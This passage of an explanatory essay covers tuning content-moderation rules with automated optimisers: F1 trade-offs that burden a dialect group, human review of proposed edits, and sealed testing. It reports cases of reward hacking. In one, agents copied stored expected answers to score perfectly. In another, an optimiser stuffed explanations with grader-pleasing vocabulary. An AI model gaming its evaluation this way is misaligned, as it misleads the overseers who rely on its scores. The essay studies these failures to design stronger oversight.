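| Violating posts caught, of 500 | 400 | 450 |
| False removals, of 9,500 permitted posts | 100 | 150 |
| Precision | 80% | 75% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| False removals in the dialect group, of 500 | 10 (2%) | 60 (12%) |
| False removals among everyone else, of 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 90 (1%) |

The tuner adopts rule B because it raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.82. All 50 additional false removals fall on the dialect group. Its members used to lose permitted posts at twice everyone else's rate, and now lose them at twelve times everyone else's rate. F1 depends on false removals only through their total, so it would still be 0.82 if those 50 had fallen on other users.

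F1 also sets a price that few operators know they are paying. If the current score is *F*, and a new rule catches ΔTP more violations, the score stays level when the number of additional false removals is

$$\Delta FP = \Delta TP\left(\frac{2}{F} - 1\right)$$

At an F1 of 0.80, each additional violation caught offsets 1.5 false removals, so the tuner would have accepted rule B if it added fewer than 75 false removals. At an F1 of 0.50, each additional catch offsets three. Nobody at the service chose these ratios, and they change as the classifier improves.

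The figures in the table are invented, but researchers have found the pattern in real classifiers. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review work from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. (Two of the three work for a company that builds moderation systems.) *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the disproportionate flags appear even when the text never mentions race.

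Even current models with high overall scores can miss more hate against some groups than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on 421 sentence templates, changing only the group named. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless items, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The groups also seemed to differ in false alarms across the full test set, but those differences mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical. They came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which the test set includes for only some groups. The risk of a false removal therefore seems to depend more on how a group talks than on whether it is mentioned. A single score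 can also hide differences between subjects. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.5% for the classifier Llama Guard 3 on hate speech overall, but 89.6% where religion is the target and 78.3% where sexuality is.

### Searching against an imperfect score

A slightly faulty score does limited harm when someone uses it once to grade a policy. But a tuner tries many texts and keeps whichever scores best, and some of those texts score well because of the fault. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when a system optimizes a score hard enough, the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and then declines. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

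The most detailed accounts of tuning written prompts come from outside moderation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of automated tuning, mostly on contract and compliance documents. In one case, a bug in the software that loaded the labels marked some violations as compliant, including an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent under test correctly flagged the agreement, but the label made this look like a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In another case, the optimiser filled the agent's explanations with vocabulary that the grading model scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. A moderation tuner could plausibly do similar damage. For example, a single batch of mislabelled posts quoting abuse might be enough for it to delete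 the exception for quotation.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* reports that when Meta's researchers rewarded a model only for its final label, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became nearly empty. The researchers then added rewards for the quality of the reasoning. An operator that wants rationales a reviewer can check will probably have to make them part of the tuner's goal, because a goal based only on correct labels doesn't reward them.

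A tuner's score can mislead simply because the gold set is small. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned the prompts of an agent that writes cited reports. The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to pick the winning prompt, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was answers copied from the training questions, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the copied answers earned nothing even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner on so few tasks with an inconsistent grader. Much of the apparent gain was therefore luck, and a tuner that picks among dozens of texts on a small gold set will get inflated scores for the same reason.

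The experiment also varied the feedback given to the optimiser. Scores on new topics rose by 0.075 when it received separate feedback on each aspect of the citations, and fell by 0.021 when it received one overall number. Each condition had only two runs, so the sizes of these changes are rough. The result is a reason to report misses and false removals separately to a moderation tuner, and people can read that report too.

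### Who makes the labels

At Meta, policy makers first label a few hundred examples, and those labels define what counts as correct. Training expert reviewers to extend the set takes a couple of months, and they then produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels takes several months and costs at least ten times as much as the original set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that policy experts at Pinterest label the gold set for the launch check described earlier, and that the model's results must also stay close to a majority vote among human labels.

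This expense explains the interest in having models do it. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertisement system at the Chinese company Tencent, where new policies keep making old labels wrong. An advert for a tutoring course that promises a shortcut to an elite school may have been acceptable when someone labelled it but may violate a policy introduced since. Tencent has hundreds of thousands of old labels and comparatively few under the new policies.

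ARGUS tunes the training data and retrains the classifier, but it does not change the policy's text. It first trains the classifier on the new human labels mixed with about 40% of the old data. It then relabels old adverts through a dispute between models. The classifier, as "Prosecutor", argues that an advert violates the new policy, and another model, the "Defender", argues that it complies. A third model, the "Umpire", looks up the relevant clauses and some human-labelled examples and gives a verdict with reasons. This verdict replaces the old label as the training target. The classifier earns a reward for reaching the same verdict, and a larger one the closer its reasoning is to the Umpire's. In the last stage, adverts that the classifier passed despite giving them a high probability of violation go through a similar dispute, in which the classifier explains its doubts.

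In a live test on a small part of Tencent's traffic, the share of violations that got through fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and false positives fell from 0.35% to 0.32%. Human experts checked both figures, which makes them better evidence than agreement among the models would be. The Defender seems to matter a good deal, since precision on the new policies dropped from 0.795 to 0.684 without it.

But the Umpire now interprets the new policies for most of the old adverts. One of Tencent's policies, for example, forbids adverts that exploit anxiety about appearance. If the Umpire reads this too broadly, the classifier is rewarded for doing the same across every old advert the Umpire relabels. People later check samples of the results and feed their labels back. They can catch a misreading this way, but only if the sample contains enough relevant adverts, and only after the classifier has learned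 the misreading.

Human labels have their own biases. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In another study, annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. A tuner will turn the annotators' habits into rules, so an operator should record who labelled the gold set and what information they had.

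### Clauses that only people may edit

The most direct way to limit a tuner is to lock part of the enforcement text. Good candidates are the exceptions for reporting abuse, the list of protected groups and any definition that comes from a law. A simple program can compare each proposal with the current text and reject any that changes a locked passage. In Wahi's system, such checks override the model that reviews proposals, so the model cannot approve a forbidden edit.

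Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that limits on edits constrain the text but not its effect on behaviour. One permitted edit can replace a large block, and many small ones can add up to a large change. For example, if the exception for quoted abuse is locked, the tuner could still add, two paragraphs further down, that slurs are never acceptable. The exception's wording would be intact, but it might no longer have any effect.

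In Wang and Song's experiment, adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the models' gap for women. One model also began to miss hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention. So a locked clause can be ineffective from the start, or can affect a group it doesn't name.

An operator can do better by attaching to each locked clause a set of posts and the decisions the clause is supposed to produce for them. Any proposal that flips one of those decisions then goes to a person, whether it changes the clause, a sentence elsewhere or a threshold. People have to write and maintain those cases. Locking also slows repairs. When the locked clause itself causes the errors, the tuner can only add text around it, and the policy gets longer and more confusing until someone rewrites the clause.

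### A ceiling for each group

An operator could also forbid any change that pushes the rate of false removals above, say, 3% in any group. Rule B, at 12%, would fail. This limit directly addresses the harm in the example, but it also takes the most resources to apply.

The difficulty is getting enough labels. If the gold set holds only 20 permitted posts from the dialect group, a single false removal gives a rate of 5%. A rule with a true rate of 2% would break the ceiling about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 12% would still pass about 8% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, where the usual error rate is 10%, an evaluator needs around 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. With ten groups, that makes 8,000 permitted posts, or roughly 27 weeks of labelling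 at 300 a week. Even these figures understate the labels needed, because a tuner that makes hundreds of proposals will get some bad ones past any noisy test by chance.

Someone must also know which posts belong to which group. Users rarely state their dialect, and guessing it from their writing creates sensitive data that the service may not want to hold.

A limit on false removals alone can favor rules that miss violations. Sabadin and colleagues ran a list of offensive keywords on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. On Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, the list flagged none of the harmless posts, which looks like perfect fairness, but it also missed every example of implicit hate. The list contained no words in that script. Each group therefore also needs a limit on missed violations, which requires a second set of labels.

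The tuner may fail to produce an acceptable rule. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tried two methods of reducing dialect bias in an older type of classifier. Overall accuracy improved slightly, but the gap in false positives between dialect groups hardly changed. An operator in this position has to keep the old rule while people collect better examples or write the new rule themselves. The operator should admit that keeping the old rule will leave some harassment up in the meantime.

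### Costs that people set

People can decide how bad each kind of mistake is and have the tuner minimise the total harm, rather than accept the weighting built into F1. Meta's researchers already describe setting a classifier's threshold to meet targets that weight mistakes this way, and the same idea extends to the text of the rules.

Suppose a false removal has a weight of 1 and a missed violation has a weight of *w*. The weighted total of errors is then 100 + 100*w* for rule A and 150 + 50*w* for rule B. The two are equal when *w* is 1. A service that considers a false removal worse than a missed insult sets *w* below 1 and keeps rule A, although rule A has the lower F1. If the violations were threats of violence and the service set *w* at 5, the total would be 600 for rule A and 400 for rule B, so the service would switch to rule B.

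This takes almost no computation, but a named person has to commit to a number. Many organisations will find that uncomfortable, because journalists can quote a statement like "we accept five wrongful removals to stop one threat". The discomfort is arguably useful, since F1 makes a similar trade without anyone having to state it. A single *w* will rarely suit a whole policy, because threats and mild insults warrant different values. The weighted error total also doesn't depend on who is affected. At *w* = 5 the dialect group still loses 12% of its permitted posts, so an operator that sets *w* still needs the ceilings.

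### A gold set the tuner cannot alter

All of these limits depend on labels, and a tuner that could change the labels could easily raise its score. Read access can be as dangerous as write access. In Wahi's early tests, agents with access to files found stored results from previous runs and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47. In a sealed environment, the same agent scored 68.1%. One test case exposed the cheating because it was accidentally impossible to pass honestly.

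Wahi's later design separates the programs that propose changes from the one that runs tests and applies edits. The proposing programs see only training examples, and the held-back cases are used only to calculate an overall pass rate. *PolicyGuard* (2026) adds a sealed test after the policy is frozen. Every labeled case held back is one the tuner can't learn from. Wahi's held-back sets mostly had four to eight cases, too few to show much beyond gross failure, and Wahi stopped holding any back for collections of fewer than twenty.

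A protected gold set also preserves its mistakes. When new slang appears or the policy changes, the labels stay the same until a person revises them. Wahi's prompt would have lost the tax rules even if the optimiser had been unable to change any labels, because the labels were already wrong. A sensible compromise is to let the tuner flag doubtful labels and have a policy expert decide whether to change them. The expert should see the flagged labels mixed with unflagged ones, because a tuner optimising for a higher score will mostly flag labels that lower its score.

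## Reviewing a proposed rule change

Even with a sensible score and several locked clauses, a tuner will propose some bad rules, and a person has to find them before they take effect. The reviewer can use the edited wording, the tuner's stated reason for the edit, the cases that prompted it and the decisions it would reverse. The policy manager who rejected the clause about slurs had only the wording, a summary and the scores.

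### One edit from start to finish

Suppose a service's harassment policy contains the clause "Do not insult a person's appearance." The tuner proposes to replace it with "Do not comment negatively on a person's appearance, including by comparing them to an animal or object." Its stated reason is that the classifier misses insults phrased as comparisons. It attaches 14 such posts from the gold set, including "you look like a boiled egg". The operator has also run both versions on 100,000 recent posts, and their labels differed on 200.

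A line-by-line check against the current rule shows that the edit adds comparisons and also replaces "insult" with "comment negatively", which covers far more. The reviewer can see from the wording whether an edit touches a locked clause, contradicts another clause or goes beyond the public rule, but cannot reliably predict from it what the classifier will do.

The tuner's stated reason explains the comparisons but not the switch to "comment negatively". A mismatch like this is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can learn from a stated reason. Otherwise the reason is weak evidence, because a language model wrote it to accompany the edit and it may have little to do with why the edit scored well.

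The 14 posts show a real problem if their labels are right. If five of them turn out to be friends teasing each other, the gold set is partly at fault and the policy may need a smaller change. But the old text missed all 14, so almost any broader clause would look good when tested on them. They also don't test whether the new clause would wrongly catch permitted posts.

The decisions that change give the best indication of what the edit does. In this example, 188 posts go from permitted to violating. The reviewer reads them and finds 110 real insults, 50 people making fun of their own looks, and 28 replies to someone who had asked for opinions on a haircut or an outfit. Another 12 posts go from violating to permitted, and nothing in the new wording explains why. These changes may be noise, because a language model can label the same post differently on different runs. The operator can check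 by running the old text twice and counting how many labels change.

The edit therefore catches 110 more insults and adds 78 false removals. If the gold set has a similar mix, the tuner will score this as a clear improvement, since at an F1 of 0.80, 110 more catches raise the score as long as they add fewer than 165 false removals. Rather than just accept or refuse the edit, the reviewer could propose a third version that keeps "insult", adds the comparisons, and exempts people who describe themselves or have asked for an opinion. The operator has to run that version too, because the reviewer's wording is as untested as the tuner's was.

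A reviewer who reads every flip (a post that the old and new versions of the rule decide differently) can still miss errors. The flips come from posts that people wrote under the old rule, and these may not include rare kinds of post, such as a burns patient repeating what strangers say to her. Appeals may reveal such posts later. The flips also leave out every post that both versions get wrong. Reading 200 flips at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes.

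### TikTok's agent and the people who review it

TikTok's policy-drafting agent handles about 30,000 videos a day. *When Rules Fall Short* describes four phases in the agent's work on each category of problem, such as clickbait.

1. Recall: the agent looks for any sign of the problem, guided by the policy's aims more than its exact words. For clickbait, the aims are genuine engagement, fairness to other creators and a good experience for viewers.
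2. Coverage: it drops videos that the existing policy already covers. When its confidence is low, it can consult the classifier that is already in service.
3. Grouping: it matches each remaining video to the known type of violation that it most resembles and treats it as a new variant. Videos that match nothing go into a pile, which the agent then divides into new groups.
4. Drafting: it updates the definitions to cover the variants, writes new definitions for the new groups and picks example videos.

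One variant was a sticker reading "#teamwork", which creators used to coax viewers into liking or following them. The clickbait policy covered false promises of interaction but did not mention that word.

TikTok requires people to review every draft because the first two phases let through some normal videos and some that the policy already covers. When the researchers tested how well the agent sorted videos into normal, covered, variant and new, its best precision was 59% for clickbait and 67% for unpleasant and disturbing content. It mistook two ordinary videos for cliffhanger bait because they contained the words "Part 2". In the grouping phase, the researchers fixed the number of new groups at four for the best-performing version, so a reviewer could receive a draft rule for a group that exists only because the software had to produce four.

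Before TikTok had the agent, a policy update took 25.8 days on average. Staff needed 4.1 days to spot a suspicious video, 7.4 to meet the policy team and settle whether existing rules covered it, and 14.3 to write the change. An update now takes 7.7 days, with 0.7 for discovery and 7.0 for human review. Because review takes up 91% of that time, a manager who wants faster updates will try to shorten the review first. The timeline also no longer includes the meeting with the policy team. The agent now makes the initial judgement about whether a case needs a new rule, and the policy team gives its view only during the review.

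The paper shows how reviewers changed an agent's draft of a rule about horror imagery. The draft, as printed, applies to a video that "features clowns, frightening girls, ghosts, and similar figures in dark tones". The final version applies to content that "presents a terrifying viewing ambiance through eerie visual elements and color tones", and lists clowns, ghosts and "terrifying brides/girls" as examples. The researchers point out how much of the draft was kept, which is fair evidence that it saved work. But the reviewers changed the test from whether certain figures appear in dark tones to whether the video creates a terrifying atmosphere. The final rule covers a terrifying video of an empty corridor, which the draft missed, but seems to no longer cover a dimly lit clown at a birthday party. It is also harder to apply consistently, since people differ over what terrifies them.

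After approval, people label videos under the new policy, and TikTok trains its classifiers on those labels. To measure the effect for clickbait, the researchers labelled the same training videos under the old and new policies, trained a classifier on each set of labels, and gave the two classifiers equal traffic in April 2025. Videos with newly identified problems made up 0.0047% of sampled views under the old policy and about 0.0040% under the new one, a drop of 14.9%, or about seven views per million.

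The paper does not report how many permitted videos the new classifier suppressed, so the 14.9% drop shows only that the new policy catches more. A much broader and worse rule could have produced a larger drop. The paper also does not report how many drafts the reviewers rejected. Without that number, nobody outside TikTok can tell whether seven days of review usually changes much, and the horror rule is a single example that the researchers chose. TikTok could fill both gaps with fairly little work by counting the drafts that reviewers reject or rewrite, and by having people label a sample of the videos that only the new classifier suppressed.

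### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

TikTok's reviewers have days for a draft. Researchers who study people checking AI output usually give them minutes, and their results are discouraging.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure attributed to an AI, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. They randomly varied whether workers who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

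The workers caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure to spot the error, they caught only 31%, which is less than the half they would have caught by tossing a coin. This matters for rule review because nearly all the serious mistakes there are conceptual. A reviewer will probably notice that an edit misspells a slur, but may well miss that it removes the exception for people who report one.

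Workers who had to supply the right figure accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. An approval form that requires a written reason only for refusals will probably discourage them in the same way. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the output and another correct it.

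Neither the bonus nor the initial run of right or wrong figures had a clear effect. Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, which is a reason not to staff a review team with people who are enthusiastic about the tuner. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show that seeing them made anyone perform worse. Its workers also had no special knowledge of emissions accounting, and a policy expert should do better than 31% on harassment rules.

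Giving people more time and better sources may not solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could improve on the answers of a chatbot they knew was usually right. In one study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question the chatbot about them. The chatbot's initial answers were right 75% of the time, but people working with it were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept those answers every time. Half of the participants also read arguments the chatbot had written for both possible answers. These arguments did not raise overall accuracy, but they helped on the questions the chatbot had got wrong.

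The other study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first recorded their own view, then read the model's answer and reasoning, then did the research. They scored about 74%, against 75% for the model alone. The research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This was true even of later participants who earned $15 for every correct answer. Half the freelancers also got a list of research questions suggested by the same model, but it did not help. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers and two did worse than nearly all of them, so the group is too small and too varied to support a firm conclusion.

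Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, in which someone who confirms one detail of an argument takes it as support for the conclusion. Part of the growth may also arise because a model is likely to go wrong on questions where online sources mislead people too. In either case, a rule reviewer who spends an extra hour checking the tuner's explanation may become more convinced without being better informed. An operator could have a model write the best case against each edit and show it beside the tuner's reason. The evidence for this is modest, because the benefit of seeing both sides was found in an exploratory analysis.

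Most of these participants knew little about their subject. A policy team's expertise is a reason to expect better, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes such expertise. They draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of an automated system lose the practice they need for when it fails. On this view, someone who approves clauses all day and no longer writes any will gradually get worse at predicting which posts a clause will catch.

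Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and a system that learns from approvals produces more of them. An operator can avoid this by keeping approvals out of the tuner's score. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents to assess, while an agent requests permission to act in the middle of a plan. That reply suits coding agents better than rule review, which can wait until the reviewer is ready. Their position paper takes its evidence from fields such as essay writing and programming, so loss of skill among rule reviewers is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

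### Sixty-seven hours of reading a day

Suppose a tuner proposes forty edits a day and each flips 200 decisions. At 30 seconds a decision, reading them all takes

$$40 \times 200 \times 30\ \text{s} = 240{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 67\ \text{hours}$$

for each day's edits. If one person can manage six hours of careful reading, the operator needs eleven people who do nothing else. Thirty seconds is not generous, either. The workers in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds on the later tables, a pace at which the day's reading would take 107 hours.

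*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI was strong or weak, or concentrating on borderline grades.

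The simplest remedy is to have the tuner submit fewer proposals. It can try hundreds of drafts overnight and submit only the three that matter most, which a reviewer could read in full in five hours. Some errors will then take longer to fix. For most rules that delay seems worth accepting, and an operator can keep a faster route for emergencies.

### Making a smaller amount of reading count

An operator that wants more than a few edits a day can have the reviewer read related edits as one batch, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The reviewer compares the rules' text in the morning with their text in the evening, and skips posts whose label changed and then changed back. If the forty edits leave 3,000 posts with a different label, the reading time falls to 25 hours. Batching can also expose the slow drift that Baum and colleagues worry about, because thirty small edits to one clause appear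 as a single large change. But it hides which edit changed the label on which post, and bad edits can be approved along with an urgent fix. Batching edits by clause and letting the reviewer refuse any single edit avoids most of these problems.

Sampling saves more time. Reading 20 of each edit's 200 flips takes just under seven hours for all forty edits. But if ten of the 200 posts are from people reporting abuse, a random sample of 20 will miss all ten about a third of the time. Rarer errors need larger samples, so it makes sense to read every flip in the areas that the locked clauses protect and sample only the rest.

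Batching and sampling reduce the reviewer's work but don't help the reviewer recognise a bad rule. Judging the cases before seeing the proposal might help. The reviewer gets the sampled posts without the new wording, the tuner's reason or either label, and decides from the public rule whether each post is a violation. Every flipped post has opposite labels under the old and new texts, so each judgement agrees with one text or the other. If the reviewer agrees with the old text on 13 posts out of 20, the edit has a problem, even if the tuner's reason for it is persuasive. The reviewer has to read the posts anyway, so this adds almost no time, and the judgements can be added to the gold set afterwards.

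Reviewers who record their view first may still change it. In both of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people wrote down their own answer before they saw the model's, and they still moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong. In the first study, their initial answers were only 55% accurate, barely better than guessing, and a policy expert should have firmer views. To give the first judgement more weight, the operator can also log it and ask for a reason if the reviewer later changes it.

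None of this shows whether the review works. An operator can test that by planting known bad edits among the real ones and recording how many the reviewer rejects. One a day gives about twenty tests a month, and a reviewer who catches only eight of the twenty has little control over the rules, even if the approval log suggests otherwise. Green wants institutions that rely on human oversight to provide this kind of evidence. The planted edits should contain conceptual errors, such as a new sentence that overrides the exception for quoted abuse without mentioning it, because a reviewer who spots every typo may still miss those. The release software must block a planted edit even if the reviewer approves it.

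Mitchell and colleagues list planted errors among their remedies, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results in performance reviews. Reviewers may also learn to look for the planted errors instead of reading the edits. If a reviewer misses several in a row, a break, a change of task or more training would be better than a reprimand.

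Planting a bad edit tests whether reviewers will reject it, but they can still approve a good edit without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Those people may use software to find and display information, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They get short notice, so that the audit tests what they understood when they approved the work rather than what they learned just before the meeting. If the team fails, the organisation must pause every release that depends on that work until someone can demonstrate the missing understanding.

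Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for AI laboratories and have not tried them on moderation rules, but the idea carries over easily. An auditor could choose ten new posts and ask whoever approved an edit how the classifier will label each of them under the old and new texts, then run the classifier with both texts and compare the results with the predictions. Someone who predicts no better than chance has approved the wording without knowing its effect. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect people to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, and rule reviewers shouldn't have to either, but reviewers should know roughly what the classifier will do. The audits might also improve reviews that no auditor examines, because a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite found that people who expect to answer for a decision tend to check it more carefully.

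An operator that can use only two of these measures should probably choose planted edits and blind judgement on a targeted sample. Blind judgement improves the decision, and planted edits show whether the improvement is enough. Comprehension audits take more of everyone's time and suit the few changes that determine what large groups of people may say.

### Letting a person steer the search

All of these reviewers see a change only after the tuner has finished writing it. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) instead lets a person direct the search as it runs. Each policy has a fixed form, with a short description, a list of what to catch, a list of what not to catch, and four examples. The system groups the classifier's mistakes by likely cause and shows the person each pattern. The person picks a pattern, or a single mistake that matters to them, and can correct the model's explanation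 of what went wrong. The system may then only add a rule to one of the lists or edit an existing one. It tests several such edits and shows the person the best ones to choose from.

Wang and her co-authors compared this with ProTeGi, an automatic optimiser that rewrites the prompt freely. Sixteen students each labelled 200 YouTube comments according to their own idea of either political hate speech or rich accounts of food culture. Both methods then revised the same starting filter over three rounds. On 100 comments that neither method had used, the F1 scores were practically the same, at 0.756 for the filters that people had steered and 0.749 for the automatic ones. The students found the steered edits easier to understand, and all sixteen preferred steering, though they described it as mentally demanding.

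They also believed that the steered filters worked better. Wang and colleagues suggest that people had fixed the mistakes they cared about most, and that a test of 100 comments might not detect this. But they accept that a few memorable examples or the effort people had put in may have influenced people's judgement. Ten YouTube creators later used the method for three weeks to sort comments on their own videos. All ten built filters they found useful, and six continued or wanted to continue.

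The result is encouraging for oversight, because people got edits they could follow without a measurable loss of accuracy. But a creator has the final say over which comments she wants to see, while a platform's policy writer has no such authority over what other people may post. One student changed some of his original labels while refining his filter, because he decided the filter should not have caught those comments. That is sensible for a personal filter, but in a platform's policy team it could mean adjusting the gold set to suit the rule. Someone who has steered an edit will also tend to think well of it, so a different person should approve it.

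### Using a second model as the reviewer

With 67 hours of reading a day, an operator will be tempted to give the review to another model. The closest evidence on whether a model has the judgement for it comes from a different field, AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most of the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

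A moderation rule is easier to judge than a research proposal in one important respect, because an operator can run it and count the flips within hours. A model can do much of that work, such as sorting 200 flips into insults, jokes and quotations, or checking a proposal against the cases attached to each locked clause. The remaining task is to decide whether people should be allowed to say the things in those posts. That judgment is closer to what *TASTE* measures, since no calculation gives the answer and the only standard is what informed people think.

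Informed people often disagree, too. Before any discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77% in the final set, which also left out pairs of proposals with similar scores. Some disagreements were substantive, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. When two policy experts disagree about a flipped post, half an hour of discussion may therefore be more useful than having a model break the tie.

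A second model used as a reviewer may also share the tuner's mistakes, especially if both run on the same underlying model. If the tuner treats reclaimed slurs as abuse, a reviewer built on the same model may well approve a clause that bans them. An operator can measure this before relying on the model's reviews by giving it the same planted edits as the human reviewers and comparing which ones each misses.

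## Testing whether the classifier follows the approved text

Two classifiers given the same approved rule can decide differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, received the same moderation policy and a post that said of a government, "Kill it with fire!" Gemma 4 treated this as political hyperbole and left the post alone, while Qwen3.5 labelled it a threat. Each model quoted passages of the policy that support its answer, so even a careful reader of the policy could not have predicted which label the post would get.

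*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research and regulation on written instructions for AI systems, finds that two common assumptions do not reliably hold: that people can infer intent from an instruction, and that they can predict a model's behaviour from it. It warns of a "false sense of control". An operator therefore has to test an approved text on the model that will apply it.

### A sealed test from start to finish

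*PolicyGuard* describes an unusually complete test of this kind. The system screens what programmers type into AI coding assistants for passwords, personal data and confidential business information, so the evidence doesn't come from moderating a platform. The classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, reads a 106-line policy and answers "allow", "block" or "review". People wrote all the edits to the policy.

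The researchers generated 2,000 prompts, about half of them sensitive, and divided them into 421 for drafting the policy, 435 for finding its errors, 217 for a hidden set and 927 for a final test. They kept all prompts built from the same template in the same set, because otherwise the policy could have scored well on sentences its writers had already seen with different names filled in.

1. Run the policy on the 435 prompts and sort the mistakes by type.
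2. Add rules or examples aimed at those mistakes and run it again. Stop once two rounds in a row bring an improvement of less than 1%.
3. Freeze the policy, the test program and the analysis. Record the policy's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character.
4. Run the hidden set and the final test once, and change nothing afterwards.

The editing took about 15 minutes over three sessions and added about ten lines. The most useful addition was an instruction for the classifier to block text with Korean confidentiality markings, since about a third of the prompts were in Korean.

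On the final test, the classifier stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%), counting "review" as stopped. Seven of the 17 false alarms were questions about procedure, such as how to replace an access key. The policy forbids secrets but does not mention questions about handling them, so a reviewer would have had trouble predicting these errors from the text.

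The classifier also got all 217 hidden prompts right, but those prompts were probably easier than the ones in the final test. At the final test's 3.2% error rate, a perfect run on 217 independent prompts would happen less than once in a thousand tries. A team that had stopped at the hidden set would have believed its policy was flawless. The larger final test still used invented prompts, and real ones may be harder.

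The policy does not describe all of the system's behaviour. About one in ten of the classifier's answers did not follow the required format, and a program had to extract the decision. If the classifier times out or gives an unreadable answer, the program blocks the prompt. That default is sensible for preventing password leaks, but on a platform it would remove permitted posts, and a reviewer who reads only the enforcement text would not know the default exists.

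The researchers then gave the frozen policy to three other models.

| Model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

With Llama, the same file lets through about 132 of the 368 sensitive prompts instead of 13. The paper's abstract gives the range for the four models as 86.4% to 96.5%, which leaves out Llama. The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the authors had corrected the policy using that model's mistakes. Still, a sealed result applies only to the combination of text and model that was tested, so an operator that replaces either needs a new test.

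A sealed test also needs new labels each time, because the set becomes part of the tuning once anyone uses its result to choose the next edit. A service whose tuner makes forty edits a day can't label a fresh set for each one, so it makes sense to save sealed tests for releases that combine many edits and to use checks that take less work in between.

### How far Bluesky's policy steers a model

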